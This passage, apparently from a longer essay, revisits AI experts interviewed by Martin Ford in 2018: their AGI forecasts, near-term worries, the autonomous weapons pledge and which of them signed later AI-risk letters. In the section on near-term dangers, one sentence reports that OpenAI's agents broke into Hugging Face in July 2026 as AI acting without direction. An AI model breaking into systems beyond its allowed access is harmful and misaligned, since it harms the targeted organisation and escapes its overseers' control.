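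Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the most accurate technical forecast of this group. He told Ford that companies were training a separate model for each problem, and that general intelligence would need one model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and use them all to learn the next. Today's language models are much like the one he described. He also thought general intelligence would need far more computing power. As a student around 1990, he had thought that 60 times more speed would let neural networks do great things, but they turned out to need about a million times more.

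Koller, a Stanford professor who had co-founded the online education company Coursera with Ng, compared the key breakthrough for AGI to a random event whose timing nobody can predict. But she was confident that AGI would then be "an engineered system" that took years or decades to build, so people could start thinking about safeguards once they knew its main components. The history of language models makes this less reassuring, because only about five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and the speed of the change surprised even Hinton and Bengio.

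Ferrucci had led the IBM team whose program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He told Ford that researchers already knew how to build AGI and "just need to prove that", but he didn't think data alone would be enough. He described his seven-year-old daughter reading that water flowing over turbines creates electricity. She could answer the textbook's question by copying the phrase, but complained that she still had no idea what electricity was. Ferrucci thought computers were doing the same kind of text matching. A correct exam answer shows understanding only if the pupil, or the model, can also deal with a question that the text doesn't answer.

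Grosz, a pioneer of computer dialogue, thought aiming at AGI was a mistake. She wanted systems that work with people, and she proposed a replacement for the Turing test. A machine would pass if it worked so well on a team that its colleagues never had to wonder why it had made a mistake no person would make. In 2018, a phone assistant could find the nearest emergency room, but if someone asked where to get a sprained ankle treated, it would probably offer a web page about ankles. She feared the same failure could kill someone who asked about a heart attack. Current chatbots handle that question, though they still sometimes make mistakes that no competent colleague would.

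### The dangers they put first

Ford didn't ask anyone to rank the risks, but most interviewees began with harms that didn't depend on AGI. Dean named jobs first. In 2016 he had joined about 20 machine learning experts and 20 economists on a White House committee that discussed AI's effect on work, and he wanted governments to help people retrain. Koller expected machines to take over the work of paralegals, cashiers and shelf-stackers within five or ten years. Supermarkets still employ many people to fill shelves, so she was too early about at least that job. Marcus saw "no real alternative" to a basic income in the long run.

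Bias came up often too. Grosz pointed out that face recognition worked best on white men because they dominated the training photographs. She thought bias in medicine was more dangerous, since researchers had for years tested drugs mainly on males, even among mice. A computer that read every paper would have the same gap, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't add the missing groups.

As examples of manipulation, Marcus cited fake news in the 2016 American election, and Bengio cited Cambridge Analytica. Grosz mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose designers, she thought, hadn't considered that not everyone talking to it would be "trying to be helpful and agreeable". Marcus and Koller also worried about hacking. Koller didn't think AI created a new kind of security risk, but she saw that central control made failures larger. A criminal who wants to stop food deliveries has to disrupt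 every independent driver separately, but could stop a whole fleet of driverless trucks at once.

This order made sense for people who thought AGI was decades away. It is harder to defend for anyone who, like Marcus, thought AGI might come by 2030, because alignment research also takes time. He partly accepted this and wanted some people to work on the problem. The nearer dangers also turned out to overlap with loss of control more than the interviews suggest. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack was both a security failure and a case of AI acting without direction.

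### The 2018 weapons pledge

Autonomous weapons were the only danger on which several interviewees made a personal commitment. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized a pledge that people should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) gives the moral reason that nobody would be to blame for the deaths, and the practical reason that weapons which make killing easy, safe for the attacker and hard to trace could start an arms race that nobody knows how to manage.

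The Future of Life Institute announced the pledge on July 18, 2018. Its press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists* (2018), named Hassabis, Russell and Bengio among the signatories, and the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) added Dean. Ford mentions that a number of his interviewees signed, so there may be others. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures.

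Not everyone on Ford's list agreed with this approach. Marcus disliked autonomous weapons but suspected a simple ban was naive, because some countries would have them anyway. Koller thought someone who synthesized a new version of smallpox would probably kill more people than killer drones. Grosz saw "extraordinary danger" in weapons but said it would take another hour to discuss what to do if an enemy built them first.

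More than 160 companies also signed the pledge, but a researcher's signature didn't commit an employer. Dean and Hassabis signed for themselves, not for Google, which dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025. A signatory at Google could personally keep the promise while the company's technology went to the armed forces, but that position is awkward because the pledge also rules out "support".

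### Who signed the later warnings

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the three later letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including Bengio's and Russell's. An early copy of the signatory list, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), also includes Marcus, who confirmed in his own writing that he signed.

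The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published in May 2023 and is a single sentence. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't commit signatories to any policy. Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis are the first three names, and Russell, Manyika and Kurzweil also signed. LeCun did not, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

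The third, from October 2025, was much more demanding. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Hinton and Bengio signed, and Russell did too. The Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015 signatures.

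This table lists everyone in Ford's book known to have signed or rejected at least one of the four texts. A dash means that the person is not known to have done either.

| | Weapons pledge, 2018 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence ban, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
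| Hinton | — | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Hassabis | Signed | — | Signed | — |
| Kurzweil | — | Objected | Signed | — |
| Manyika | — | — | Signed | — |
| Marcus | — | Signed | — | — |
| Dean | Signed | — | — | — |
| LeCun | — | Did not sign | Did not sign | — |
| Ng | — | Objected | — | — |

All four entries would be dashes for the remaining 13: Bostrom, Breazeal, Brooks, el Kaliouby, Etzioni, Ferrucci, Grosz, Johnson, Koller, Li, Pearl, Rus and Tenenbaum.

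Two texts from 2026 are roughly comparable. In March, the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a call for AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, but its website doesn't show the number of signatures. In October, Hinton was among several hundred scientists who asked for an international body to set containment standards. Neither text yet allows a fair comparison of all 23 people.

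At least six of the 23 signed the extinction statement, compared with three for the pause letter and three for the ban. Three of those six, Hassabis, Manyika and Kurzweil, worked for Google, which could support the statement without changing any of its plans. The six include three of the seven leaders of deep learning in Ford's grouping but only one of the eight agnostics and critics, Russell. One likely reason is that people who expected deep learning to stall saw less to fear from it, though Pearl was an exception.

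### How much a signature tells us

A genuine signature is good evidence that someone accepted a text's main point. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that pranksters had added false names to the pause letter after it leaked early. The institute said it had since checked the names at the top of the list, and it accepted that not every signatory agreed with it completely.

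Marcus is an example of partial agreement. He explained in 2023 that he hadn't become much more worried about superintelligence. He supported the pause because unreliable chatbots were already reaching millions of people and could spread misinformation or help criminals. His signature was not an endorsement of Bostrom's argument. Signatories can also differ about what a text asks for. The October 2025 statement contains the word "prohibition", but Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

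A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Suppose half of a group is seriously worried about AI. Half of the worried people sign a letter, and so do 5 percent of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

P(worried | signed) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025) ≈ 91%,

P(worried | did not sign) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.475) ≈ 34%.

With these invented numbers, signing raises the chance that someone is worried from 50 to 91 percent, but not signing lowers that chance only to 34 percent. The gap would be smaller for a text that many unworried people would also sign.

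People who didn't sign may not have been asked, or may share the worry but reject the remedy. Kurzweil objected to the pause because its limit was too vague and laboratories would find it hard to coordinate, but he signed the extinction statement two months later. Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out, and he thought a pause was impossible. Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to make the danger famous, isn't among the several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displays first, though he may be on the longer full list. In his recent work, he fears that a ban might become permanent, which gives him a reason to be wary of one.

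A signature also doesn't show what someone will do afterwards. In May 2023, Bengio and Hassabis both signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI warranted a global effort. Bengio then founded a laboratory to build AI without goals of its own, while Hassabis continued to lead one of the companies competing to build AGI.
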